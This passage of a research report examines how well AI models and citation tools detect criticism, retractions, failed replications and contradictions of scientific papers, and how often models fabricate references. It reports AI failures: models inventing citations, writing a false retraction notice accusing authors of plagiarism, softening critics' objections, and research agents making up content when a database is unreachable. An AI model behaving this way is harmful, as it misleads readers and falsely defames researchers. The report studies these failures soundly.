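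It is harder to say how much better the leading models would do. If annotators disagree about whether a sentence is critical, even an excellent reader will seem to make mistakes. It is also unknown whether these models would miss mild criticism or see criticism the author did not intend.

### How scite sorts citations

Many researchers see citation labels through scite, a commercial index that had collected more than a billion citation statements by March 2022. It obtains articles from publishers, preprint servers and open archives, then extracts each citing sentence along with the sentences before and after it. A machine-learning classifier labels each passage "supporting", "contrasting" or "mentioning". On average, 92.6% of passages are labelled mentioning, 6.5% supporting and 0.8% contrasting.

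Scite labels a citation as supporting or contrasting only if the citing authors back their judgement with evidence, such as their own results, or with a theoretical argument. Its founders give the example of a sentence that calls Andrew Wakefield's paper linking vaccination to autism "now-discredited". They classify it as "mentioning" because the citing authors present no evidence of their own against the paper. This rule is sensible for an index that tracks whether later research has tested a claim, but the label leaves out the word "discredited", which matters most to someone who wants to know how other scientists received the paper.

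*Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown, 2023) tested an earlier version of scite on 324 citations of retracted pharmacy papers. The citations all came from systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a question. Scite had classified only 98 of them. For most of the others, it either had no record of the citation or lacked the full text of the review.

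| Label for the 98 citations | Scite | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

Bakker and colleagues classed 17 citations as contrasting, and Scite labelled none of them that way. But the researchers used their own definitions, counting a citation as contrasting if the review described the paper as retracted or discussed concerns about it, and as supporting if the review included the paper in its results without serious criticism.

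Two of scite's founders and two colleagues, all shareholders in the company that owns it, objected to this in *Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025). They argued that noting a retraction isn't the same as presenting evidence against a paper, so the test measured something the classifier wasn't built to do. They gave three passages from other reviews to show how the two sets of definitions would differ.

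The three examples were weak. In *Authors' Reply to Rife et al* (Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown, 2025), the librarians pointed out that one passage apparently cited a paper that had been corrected, not retracted. They would have labelled another "mentioning", as scite did. The third came from a study about retractions, a kind of article they had not set out to assess. Their reply also wrongly states that they, like scite, classified most of the citations as "mentioning", when their original count was 39 of 98.

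Rife and colleagues are right that the test can't show how accurately scite applies its own definitions, and no independent evaluation using those definitions seems to have appeared since. But the result matters to readers who assume that "contrasting" covers all criticism, because scite's labels identified none of the 17 reviews that had flagged a problem with a paper. Scite also offered no label for 70% of the citations, a gap that doesn't depend on definitions. A model that relied on scite in 2022 would have had to open the unlabelled reviews itself.

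### Why rare criticism produces false alarms

A classifier can make few mistakes and still be wrong about many of the citations it flags, because critical citations are rare. Suppose it finds 70% of critical citations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows the results for 1,000 citations at two rates from the previous section, 2.4% for immunology and 0.8% for scite.

| | 2.4% critical | 0.8% critical |
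|---|---|---|
| Critical citations | 24 | 8 |
| Correctly flagged (70%) | 16.8 | 5.6 |
| Wrongly flagged (1% of the rest) | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Precision | 63% | 36% |

If *p* is the share of citations that are critical, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The classifier has the same recall and false-alarm rate in both columns, but its precision drops because there are two thirds fewer critical citations to find. The number of false alarms barely changes, since nearly all the citations are non-critical in both columns.

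The high precision that Ding and colleagues report would also fall if critical citations were rarer. In their sample, 28% of citations were critical, and Qwen3-Max wrongly flagged 4.6% of the others. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would fall from 89% to about 34% if 2.4% of citations were critical, and to about 15% if 0.8% were. These projections are rough because the false-alarm rate is based on only five false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1.5% or as high as 10%.

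Counting flags without checking them can also give a misleading total. In the table, the classifier flags about 27 citations when 24 are critical, which is close only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. When 8 are critical, it flags between 15 and 16, almost twice the true number.

The problem is smaller for papers that are already controversial. About 5% of citations of the rebutted fisheries papers were critical, and at that rate the same classifier would have a precision of 79%. The problem is worst for papers that nobody has criticised, because every flag is false. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a paper with 100 citations and no critics has a 63% chance of getting at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. A model could then wrongly report that "some researchers have disputed the findings".

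The classifier flags only about 27 of every 1,000 citations, so someone can read the flagged passages and remove most false alarms quickly. A stronger model could do this too. Finding the critical citations that the classifier missed takes far more work, because they are scattered among the more than 970 passages it did not flag. High recall is therefore worth some extra false alarms in a system that checks its own flags.

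### Criticism that is easy to misread

The published tests don't report separate scores for blunt and subtle criticism. The made-up sentences below show where the usual method is likely to fail, and some of the results above suggest how.

**Polite or hedged criticism.** A specialist would probably read "Smith's intriguing result awaits confirmation in uncontaminated samples" as an accusation that Smith's samples were contaminated. Taken literally, the sentence is a compliment and a request for more work, so it might be labelled "background" or "future work" under ACL-ARC. Under scite's rule it would be "mentioning", because it contains no evidence. In these tests, gpt-oss-20b often fell back on "background", so a model that behaved like it might miss the accusation. Qwen3-Max gave some other label to 11 of the 50 passages that the annotator considered neutral, so a model with that tendency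 might mistake ordinary courtesy for an accusation.

Some criticism contains no evaluative language. "We found no arsenic in the purified DNA" contradicts a cited paper only if that paper reported arsenic there. To recognise such criticism, a model has to know what the cited paper claimed, but Liu and colleagues deliberately withheld the titles of cited works from their model. Bezerra and Amancio found that adding abstracts didn't reliably help, but their benchmarks have no label for contradiction, so the abstracts had little chance to help.

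Criticism of a cited work can be spread over several sentences, as in this example: "Smith reported a cure in 60% of patients. The trial enrolled 200 people. Half of them left before the final examination. The analysis counted those who left as cured." The citation is in the first sentence, and the objection is in the third and fourth. A program that extracts only the citing sentence and one sentence on either side would get a neutral description of a trial. Benchmarks miss this problem because their test items are single sentences. As Bezerra and Amancio note, Lauscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that real citations often run over several sentences and serve more than one purpose.

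Taking whole paragraphs, as Ding and colleagues did, would catch the objection. But a paragraph may discuss five papers and fault only one, and the model then has to work out which. If it chooses wrongly, it applies a real objection to the wrong paper.

**Some citations praise a work before criticising it**, as in "Smith's pioneering study opened the field, but its samples were too small to support the main claim." A scheme that allows one label per citation can record either the praise or the criticism, but not both. Ding and colleagues allowed several labels and also recorded the overall attitude of each passage. Of the 41 passages that the annotator judged negative, Qwen3-Max labelled 39 negative and two positive, but nobody counted how many of the 41 began with praise.

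The criticism can also come first, as in "Although Smith's sample was small, the finding has held up." The writer criticises the sample but accepts the result. A model that reports only "criticised for its small sample" would state the objection correctly but misrepresent the critic's overall view. When a model writes the citing sentence, it may instead soften the criticism, as discussed in a later section.

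A sentence may cite two papers and support one's criticism of the other, as in "Jones showed that Smith's samples were contaminated, and our tests confirm it." The model needs to know which citation it is labelling, so Koloveas and colleagues marked one with a tag and told the model to consider only that one.

If the authors cite only Jones, the tag doesn't help. An index would record a supporting citation of Jones's paper and nothing for Smith's, even though a second group has now confirmed the objection with its own tests. A program that reads only the articles citing Smith would miss this one. To find it, the program also has to read the articles that cite each published critique.

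## Can models find out that a paper has been retracted or contradicted?

A retraction is the easiest kind of published criticism for a model to report. A model may overlook polite or hedged criticism, but a retraction is hard to misread, because the journal publishes a notice withdrawing the paper, usually with reasons. These notices are public, and a program can look them up in the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, distributes for free.

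The record still has gaps. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Ivan Oransky, who cofounded Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive. Publishers also mark retracted papers in very different ways. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) points out that this labelling determines whether search systems can respond to a retraction.

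A search tool that misses retractions will probably miss critical comments too, because a comment usually leaves no label on the paper it criticises. This inference is weaker for a closed-book model, which could miss a retraction announced only in one short notice but still report a famous objection repeated in hundreds of articles.

A tool's success at detecting retractions is little evidence that it can detect other criticism, because it can check a paper's identifier against a list without reading what any critic wrote. A retraction also doesn't show that experts reject the paper's claim, since a plagiarised finding, for example, can still be correct. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons for about 12,650 retractions, many of which had several. Errors or unreliable results were among the reasons for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and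 duplicate publication for 10%.

### What models know without searching

In 2025, Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small ChatGPT model, the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or disputed articles and asked it 30 times to assess the quality of each. According to Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a serious reliability concern, and most rated the article highly, though five described the study as part of a controversy.

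The researchers deliberately did not ask about retractions, because an ordinary user wouldn't. The test therefore shows that the model did not mention the retractions unprompted, but not whether it had information about them. The researchers also asked the model whether specific claims from retracted articles were true. Almost two thirds of the time, it answered that the claim was likely true, partially true or consistent with research. It called a claim false in only 1% of cases, though some of the claims may well have been true.

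Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three open models, without web access, whether 161 of the same articles had been retracted. All had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before any of the models' training data ended. The articles had attracted a lot of attention on social media, so the models had a good chance of having learned about the retractions. Yet GPT OSS 120B recognised only 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models mostly recognised the same articles, so combining their answers would have raised the total only to 22%.

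The models often explained a "not retracted" answer by noting that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were scanning the text rather than recalling information about the article. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. In one serious case of what this report calls a misattributed critique, Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the passages that Thelwall quotes from the journal's notice concern the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

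Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 sound articles from eight journals, and false accusations were rare. When the models saw only the title and abstract, as in the test on retracted articles, they made 28 false accusations and gave 48,803 correct answers, an error rate of about 0.06%. The paper's abstract instead compares 55 false accusations with the 34,070 articles, but the 55 are pooled across models that were each asked about every article. The 55 also come from a run in which the models read the full text and 46,968 answers were missing or unusable.

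These figures show how much an answer should change a reader's belief. Together, the three models gave the wrong answer for 410 of 483 retracted cases, or 85%. They answered "not retracted" almost 100% of the time for sound articles. That answer therefore multiplies the odds of a retraction by 0.849 / 0.9994, or about 0.85. The table applies this to three starting estimates. The lowest is the share of 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 that journals later retracted, according to Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*

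| Chance of retraction before asking | After "not retracted" | After "retracted" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.041% | 0.035% | 10% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 97% |
| 50% | 46% | 99.6% |

An answer of "retracted" is much more informative than "not retracted", which is almost uninformative, but for a randomly chosen paper it would still be wrong about nine times in ten. Using the full-text error count would barely change the middle column, but it would lower the chance that a "retracted" answer is right from 10% to about 5%. Both answers are probably even less informative for obscure papers, because the hit rate comes from famous retractions.

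A false accusation from a model can look convincing. In the full-text run, one model wrote an entire retraction notice for a sound article, accusing its authors of copying text, equations and figures from earlier publications. Thelwall also asked the models whether the sound articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. They answered "yes" for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and journal, but a manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases. A model's own judgement of a paper therefore can't replace knowing whether a journal retracted it.

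Chatbots wrongly flagged papers as retracted far more often in a 2025 study by Konradin Metze and colleagues, which Retraction Watch describes in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications: 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions on Retraction Watch's leaderboard, and 32 works by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound ones. They also flagged about 4.5% of the other authors' work.

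The 18% is about 300 times the rate in Thelwall's test, most likely because Thelwall's prompts contained no author names, while Boldt's notorious name appeared throughout Metze's list. A chatbot that associates Boldt with retractions but can't identify the retracted papers has to guess. Half of Boldt's papers on the list were retracted, and a paper that an average chatbot left unflagged still had at least a 38% chance of having been retracted.

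Training data may explain part of the problem. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Gracia does not show that any model's errors come from this collection.

Another of Gracia's tests, run in October 2026, suggests that models could use the missing information if they had it. Five open models had to choose between the original and the corrected wording of passages in European Union law. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When labels identified the correction and gave the dates, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. The task is easy with labels, but a retraction notice is a similarly clear label.

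### What changes when a tool can search

A search can show that a paper is labelled as retracted, although many tools in 2025 failed to find the label or pass it on. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They chose the 10 most cited retracted articles and five recently retracted ones. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article, then asked whether it was retracted and why.

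| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are designed specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several research tools may miss new retractions because they rely on their own databases.

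Requiring five correct answers is a strict standard. A tool that answered each question correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right for only about eight of the 15 articles. The researchers also marked an answer wrong if it called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. That makes sense for a test of retractions, but it means the scores understate how often the tools alerted readers to a problem with an article.

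In another respect the scoring was generous, because a tool that left the retracted article out of a topic overview got credit even if it had simply failed to find it. Some ratings also changed when the researchers repeated each question, for about 3% of ChatGPT 4's answers and 25% of Consensus's.

MIT Technology Review tested four search tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five. This suggests that many of its earlier failures were due to missing data rather than poor reading.

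*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, compares how AI research tools handled a famous retraction and a quiet one. Journal articles had discussed the famous paper, a 2020 study of mentorship in science, but Tay found none that mentioned the quiet one. Ai2 ScholarQA reported only the famous retraction, probably because it relied on citing articles. Undermind reported only the quiet one, because its record of that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and its record of the famous paper did not. OpenAI's and Google's research agents found both retractions by searching the open web, where Retraction Watch had a post about the quiet paper.

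Tay's comparison used only one paper of each kind, so it can't give reliable rates, but it shows where warnings get lost. The search index behind scite's assistant marked the papers as retracted, yet the assistant summarised the famous one without a warning. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages and asked for a summary, neither OpenAI's o3 nor Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the retraction. Such models may report the stamp if someone asks about it, but a reader who doesn't suspect a retraction won't know to ask.

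Some tools, including Scopus AI, avoid the problem by removing retracted papers from their results. This protects people gathering evidence on a topic, but it doesn't help someone who asks how a particular paper was received, because the tool hides both the paper and its retraction.

A useful test must distinguish between relying on a retracted paper and discussing its retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score equal to one minus the share of claim-supporting citations that rely on retracted work without a warning. An answer with ten claim-supporting citations would score 0.8 if two of them relied on retracted papers without a warning.

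A model can get a high score because it rarely finds the retracted papers. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 47 of them. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper, without mentioning the retraction, but made up references in 82 answers. If those references count as citations, DeepSeek would score close to 1, far above ChatGPT.

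The strongest systems of December 2026 are newer than all the search tools in these tests and probably do better, since the best research agents of 2025 already passed Tay's small test. But even an excellent model can't report a retraction if its search tool has filtered it out or failed to label it.

### Predicting a failed replication or knowing about one

A failed replication is harder to find than a retraction, because it normally appears as a separate article and leaves the original paper unmarked. Most later citations don't mention it either, as discussed earlier. A model might predict that a finding probably won't replicate because the sample was small and the result surprising. A statement that other researchers tried to repeat the study and failed is instead a report of published evidence, so a reader can ask for the source.

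A program could also pick out papers at higher risk of retraction by checking whether they cite retracted work, without knowing of any criticism. Mohasel Arjomandi found that 0.27% of biomedical papers that cited one already retracted paper were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of papers that cited none. This check would miss most retractions, though, because 84% of the papers that journals later retracted had cited no retracted work.

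Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried to predict whether studies would replicate by having models answer as if they were participants. They used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project that had confirmed nine of them and failed to confirm five. For each study, they collected 1,000 simulated responses and tested whether these showed the original effect.

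The best highlighted result came from Mistral 7B, a small open model, which had an F1 of 0.77 for identifying studies that replicate, based on the 11 studies that produced usable responses. Seven of the 11 had replicated, so predicting success every time would give an F1 of 0.78. Mistral did identify three of the four studies that failed to replicate, but four failures are too few to establish much. GPT-4o did slightly worse, with an F1 of 0.67 on ten studies.

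Models can also rerun a study's analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 data for 180 published studies, usually with the full paper, and had it write and run the statistical code. In the 169 studies with usable results, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 did about as well.

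Claude's reanalysis is a useful check on a paper, but it can't replace looking up what other researchers found. Human analysts had already reanalysed the data for 82 of the studies. They agreed with the original conclusion in 83% of these, while Claude agreed in 95%. The effect sizes Claude calculated were also almost unrelated to theirs (a correlation of 0.11). A reader who relied on Claude's reanalysis alone would have missed some of the human analysts' doubts.

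*ReplicatorBench* (2026) goes further and tests agents on several stages of a replication, from finding new data to interpreting the result. GPT-5 classified the outcome best, ahead of OpenAI's o3. The benchmark again measures whether a model can help produce evidence, not whether it knows what others have published.

A direct test of that knowledge would ask a model whether anyone had tried to repeat a given study and what they found. Projects such as Many Labs 2 provide the correct answers for some studies. The test should include successful replications, because otherwise a model that assumed every famous psychology finding had failed to replicate would score perfectly. It should also include studies that nobody has tried to repeat, to see whether the model makes up a replication.

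### Searching for findings that contradict a paper

Many findings that conflict with a paper aren't presented as replications. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced ContraCrow, a system for finding such conflicts. It used the team's research agent, PaperQA2, which ran on models now more than two years old. ContraCrow extracted an average of about 35 claims from each paper and searched the literature for evidence against each claim. It then used an 11-point scale to rate how strongly the evidence contradicted the claim.

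In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, ContraCrow flagged 6.85% of the claims as contradicted, an average of 2.34 per paper. For example, a 2010 paper linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in colorectal cancer to longer survival, but a 2011 paper linked them to shorter survival. Experts reviewed 100 of the flagged claims, along with the system's evidence and reasoning, and agreed that 70% were contradicted.

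Skarlinski and colleagues worried that ContraCrow's reasoning might have swayed the experts, so they gave experts the same passages without it, for a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims. These experts agreed with one another on 75.5% of the claims but with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. The researchers still describe 1.64 validated contradictions per paper (70% of 2.34) as a lower bound for biology. That seems too confident, because the 70% comes from the experts who had seen ContraCrow's reasoning.

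False alarms are again a concern because contradictions are rare. On a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false statements, ContraCrow wrongly flagged 7% of the true ones, about the same as the share of claims it flagged in real papers. Its false-alarm rate must be lower in real papers, because at 7% nearly every flag there would be false, and the experts' reviews suggest otherwise. The benchmark result is still a good reason to check each flag. ContraCrow's 88% precision and 7% false-alarm rate on the benchmark also imply that it caught only about half of the false statements.

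Two papers can contradict each other without anyone having published a criticism of either. The later LEF1 paper may not even mention the earlier one. Unless someone has pointed out the conflict in print, a model that writes "critics have disputed the 2010 result" is inventing a critique. A contradiction also doesn't show which paper is wrong. ContraCrow also flagged an old claim that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside cells, which later research had simply updated.

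PaperQA2 could use only the text of papers. In February 2026, White, Braza and colleagues announced in *Introducing PaperQA3* that the new version can also read figures and tables. This should help it find conflicting results that authors report only in a table.

Two findings can also appear to conflict because they describe different circumstances. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory threshold for antibiotic resistance that worked in Greek intensive-care units but misclassified 30% of resistant bacteria in a Thai study. The bacterial strains and tests may have differed, so both reports could be right. The paper's benchmark tests whether models can identify such explanations for 11,865 pairs of claims. But a small language model assigned many of the labels, and a check with a model from another family showed little agreement (kappa =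 0.20). Low scores on the benchmark may therefore be due to incorrect labels as much as to the models' mistakes.

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, avoided uncertain labels by constructing a puzzle with a known best answer. Twelve imaginary laboratories reported whether various treatments raised or lowered a measurement, but every increase and decrease might have been swapped in some laboratories' records. Pairs of laboratories had run the same experiments, so comparing their reports showed which records were probably swapped. The best solution satisfied 23 of 24 constraints. Another solution satisfied 22 but could fit expected biology better.

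When the constraints appeared as plain logic, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best solution in 90% of the 48 cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the same constraints appeared as scientific reports and biology favoured a rival solution, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best one in 65% of cases. Claude found it in 27% and chose the rival in 71%. After the researchers reworded the reports so that biology no longer favoured either solution, Claude found the best one in 79% of cases.

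The wording of the request also affected Claude's results. Claude succeeded in 44% of cases when it was given the biologically slanted reports and told to formalise the evidence. Adding a sentence explaining that two laboratories had run each experiment raised this to 92%. That sentence made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 85% of cases with it and 88% without it.

Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that the solution that satisfies the most constraints is always better science. A report that conflicts with well-established biology may be mistaken, but a model that leaves out such reports without saying so could omit the findings a reader asked it to look for.

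## Do models invent critics, or soften what real critics wrote?

A model asked who criticised the arsenic paper can get the answer wrong in three ways. It might cite a technical comment that doesn't exist (a *hallucinated reference*). It might cite a real comment for an objection that isn't in it, as in the earlier example of Cotner and Hall and the DNA purification. Or it might cite Rosemary Redfield's comment correctly but soften it, for instance by saying that she suggested further tests when she argued that the team had not purified its DNA properly.

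A reader can usually catch a hallucinated reference by searching for it, and a misattribution by opening the source. Softening is harder to notice because the source exists and discusses the point. It is also the least studied of the three errors.

### How each error arises

A closed-book model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by choosing likely next words. References follow such a regular pattern that a model can produce a plausible surname, title and journal even if no paper combines them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

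A model with a search tool can copy references from the documents it finds, but may still invent something when the search fails. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a study by the phone maker Oppo in which agents that couldn't access a database made up the missing content instead of changing their plan.

A model working from memory can misattribute an objection if it has learned the objection and several critics' names, but not who said what. When the model has the documents, the risk comes mainly from combining them. Hirsch and colleagues found that when Nvidia's research agent AI-Q copied passages from single documents, only 3.8% of the passages had lost context they needed. When it summarised all the documents returned by a search, 62.0% of its sentences contained an error, although that figure includes missing citations.

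The causes of softening are less certain. A closed-book model's training data about a criticised paper is probably mostly neutral or favourable, since few later authors mention the criticism. A model given the critic's own text avoids this problem but may drop the sharpest point when it condenses a page into a sentence. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may also soften criticism because they tend to be agreeable or because they exaggerate the politeness of scientific writing.

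### References written from memory

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 to 2025, including one by Walters and Wilder (2023), models made up between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they gave. The rates are lower for newer models but still high.

Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. They ran the tests in April and July 2026, and the newest model dated from May. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Across all the models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses gave a real paper with every detail correct.

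Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the references. Declining is often the right response, but 24 of the 26 models did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

Fifty of the 69 passages contained a fabricated reference when they were published, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the gap, which may have raised the rates. But a model is in much the same position when someone asks it for the critics of a paper that nobody has criticised, because the request assumes that an answer exists.

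Even when a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the list of authors was correct only 51.7% of the time. Typically, the first author was right and the model had made up the others. In an answer about a paper's reception, this error would attribute criticism to people who had not criticized the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, but Opus named the authors correctly for 78.7% of them and Sonnet for 28.7%.

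### False references in published papers

Many authors evidently don't check the references that a model suggests. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They extracted the title from each reference, searched for a similar one in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove items that weren't academic references, such as news stories, corrected badly extracted titles, and searched again. They looked up the remaining 1.54% in Google Scholar.

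Some real references also fail to match, for example because a journal is obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how common unmatched references were before ChatGPT, when the rate was fairly stable, and attributed the later rise above that rate to language models. They did not label individual references as false.

| Source of papers | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
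|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four sources gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. They give no margin of error for this total in the main text but call it very likely a lower bound, partly because their method looks only for titles that don't exist and so misses real titles with invented authors. The exact number is much less certain than the rise, since it also depends on the projection from August and on PubMed Central, which supplied about 64% of that month's estimate and which the researchers sampled at 10%.

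Smaller audits that checked references one by one found the same rise. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found no untraceable or reworded cited titles in the 2021 proceedings of four computing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread over 13 of 353 papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and Barbre, 2026) reports that confirmed hallucinated references at a computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites a biomedical audit in which the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

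The false references tend to credit well-known people. Their author names were 22.2% less likely than those on real references to match an existing researcher, but the researchers who did match had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited on comparable real references. The names were also somewhat more often male. If models invent critics in the same way, a made-up objection will often carry the name of a prominent scholar in the field, which makes it more believable.

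Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived. Some hallucinated references now have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them. A reader who searches for a suspicious comment and finds such an entry could wrongly conclude that the comment exists, so it is safer to open the document itself.

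### How retrieval reduces fabrication

OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, shows how much a search tool can help. Asai, He and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages.

When someone asks a question, one model finds the 100 passages closest to it in meaning. The system adds results from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar and a web search. A second model reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance, and the best passages (ten for questions that require several papers) go to the model that writes the answer. That model drafts an answer citing the passages, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it checks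 that statements have supporting citations and adds any that are missing.

OpenScholar's citations point to passages it has retrieved, so the model has little opportunity to invent a paper. In the same study, GPT-4o without retrieval made up 78% to 90% of its citations. Asai and colleagues also scored how well citations supported the answers, using an F1 that combines the share of citations that support their statement with the share of statements that have adequate support. On four sets of questions that required several papers, GPT-4o alone scored below 1 out of 100, while OpenScholar with a small 8-billion-parameter model scored between 42.8 and 56.8.

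Those scores mean that many statements lack proper support, even though Asai and colleagues describe OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with that of human experts. Either experts also cite imperfectly or the measure is strict. The final step may itself cause some errors, because a model that writes a claim first and looks for a citation afterwards may cite a passage that only seems to fit.

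The search could also miss critics. OpenScholar's keyword search returns the most cited papers for each keyword, and its ranking gives extra weight to citation counts. Critical comments tend to rank low on citations, as the fisheries rebuttals did. For paywalled papers that it finds online, OpenScholar reads only the abstract, which may not mention the objection. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release about the study, reports the researchers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

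### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Commercial research agents search far more widely than OpenScholar, and studies of their citations measure two different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025 had ever existed. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses counted as hallucinated because they didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. These figures are approximate because the archive is incomplete.

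Research agents had a higher error rate than simpler models with search (10.7% compared with 4.8%), mostly because of one agent. Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. This kind of error is easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking addresses, the share of broken addresses fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

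A working address says nothing about whether the page supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that almost all their citations pointed to real records. Two models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, then judged from titles and abstracts whether each real source supported the statement that cited it. These are GLM-5.1's verdicts, with Claude's figure for unsupported citations in the last column:

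| Agent's model | Real citations | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported | Not supported, according to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |

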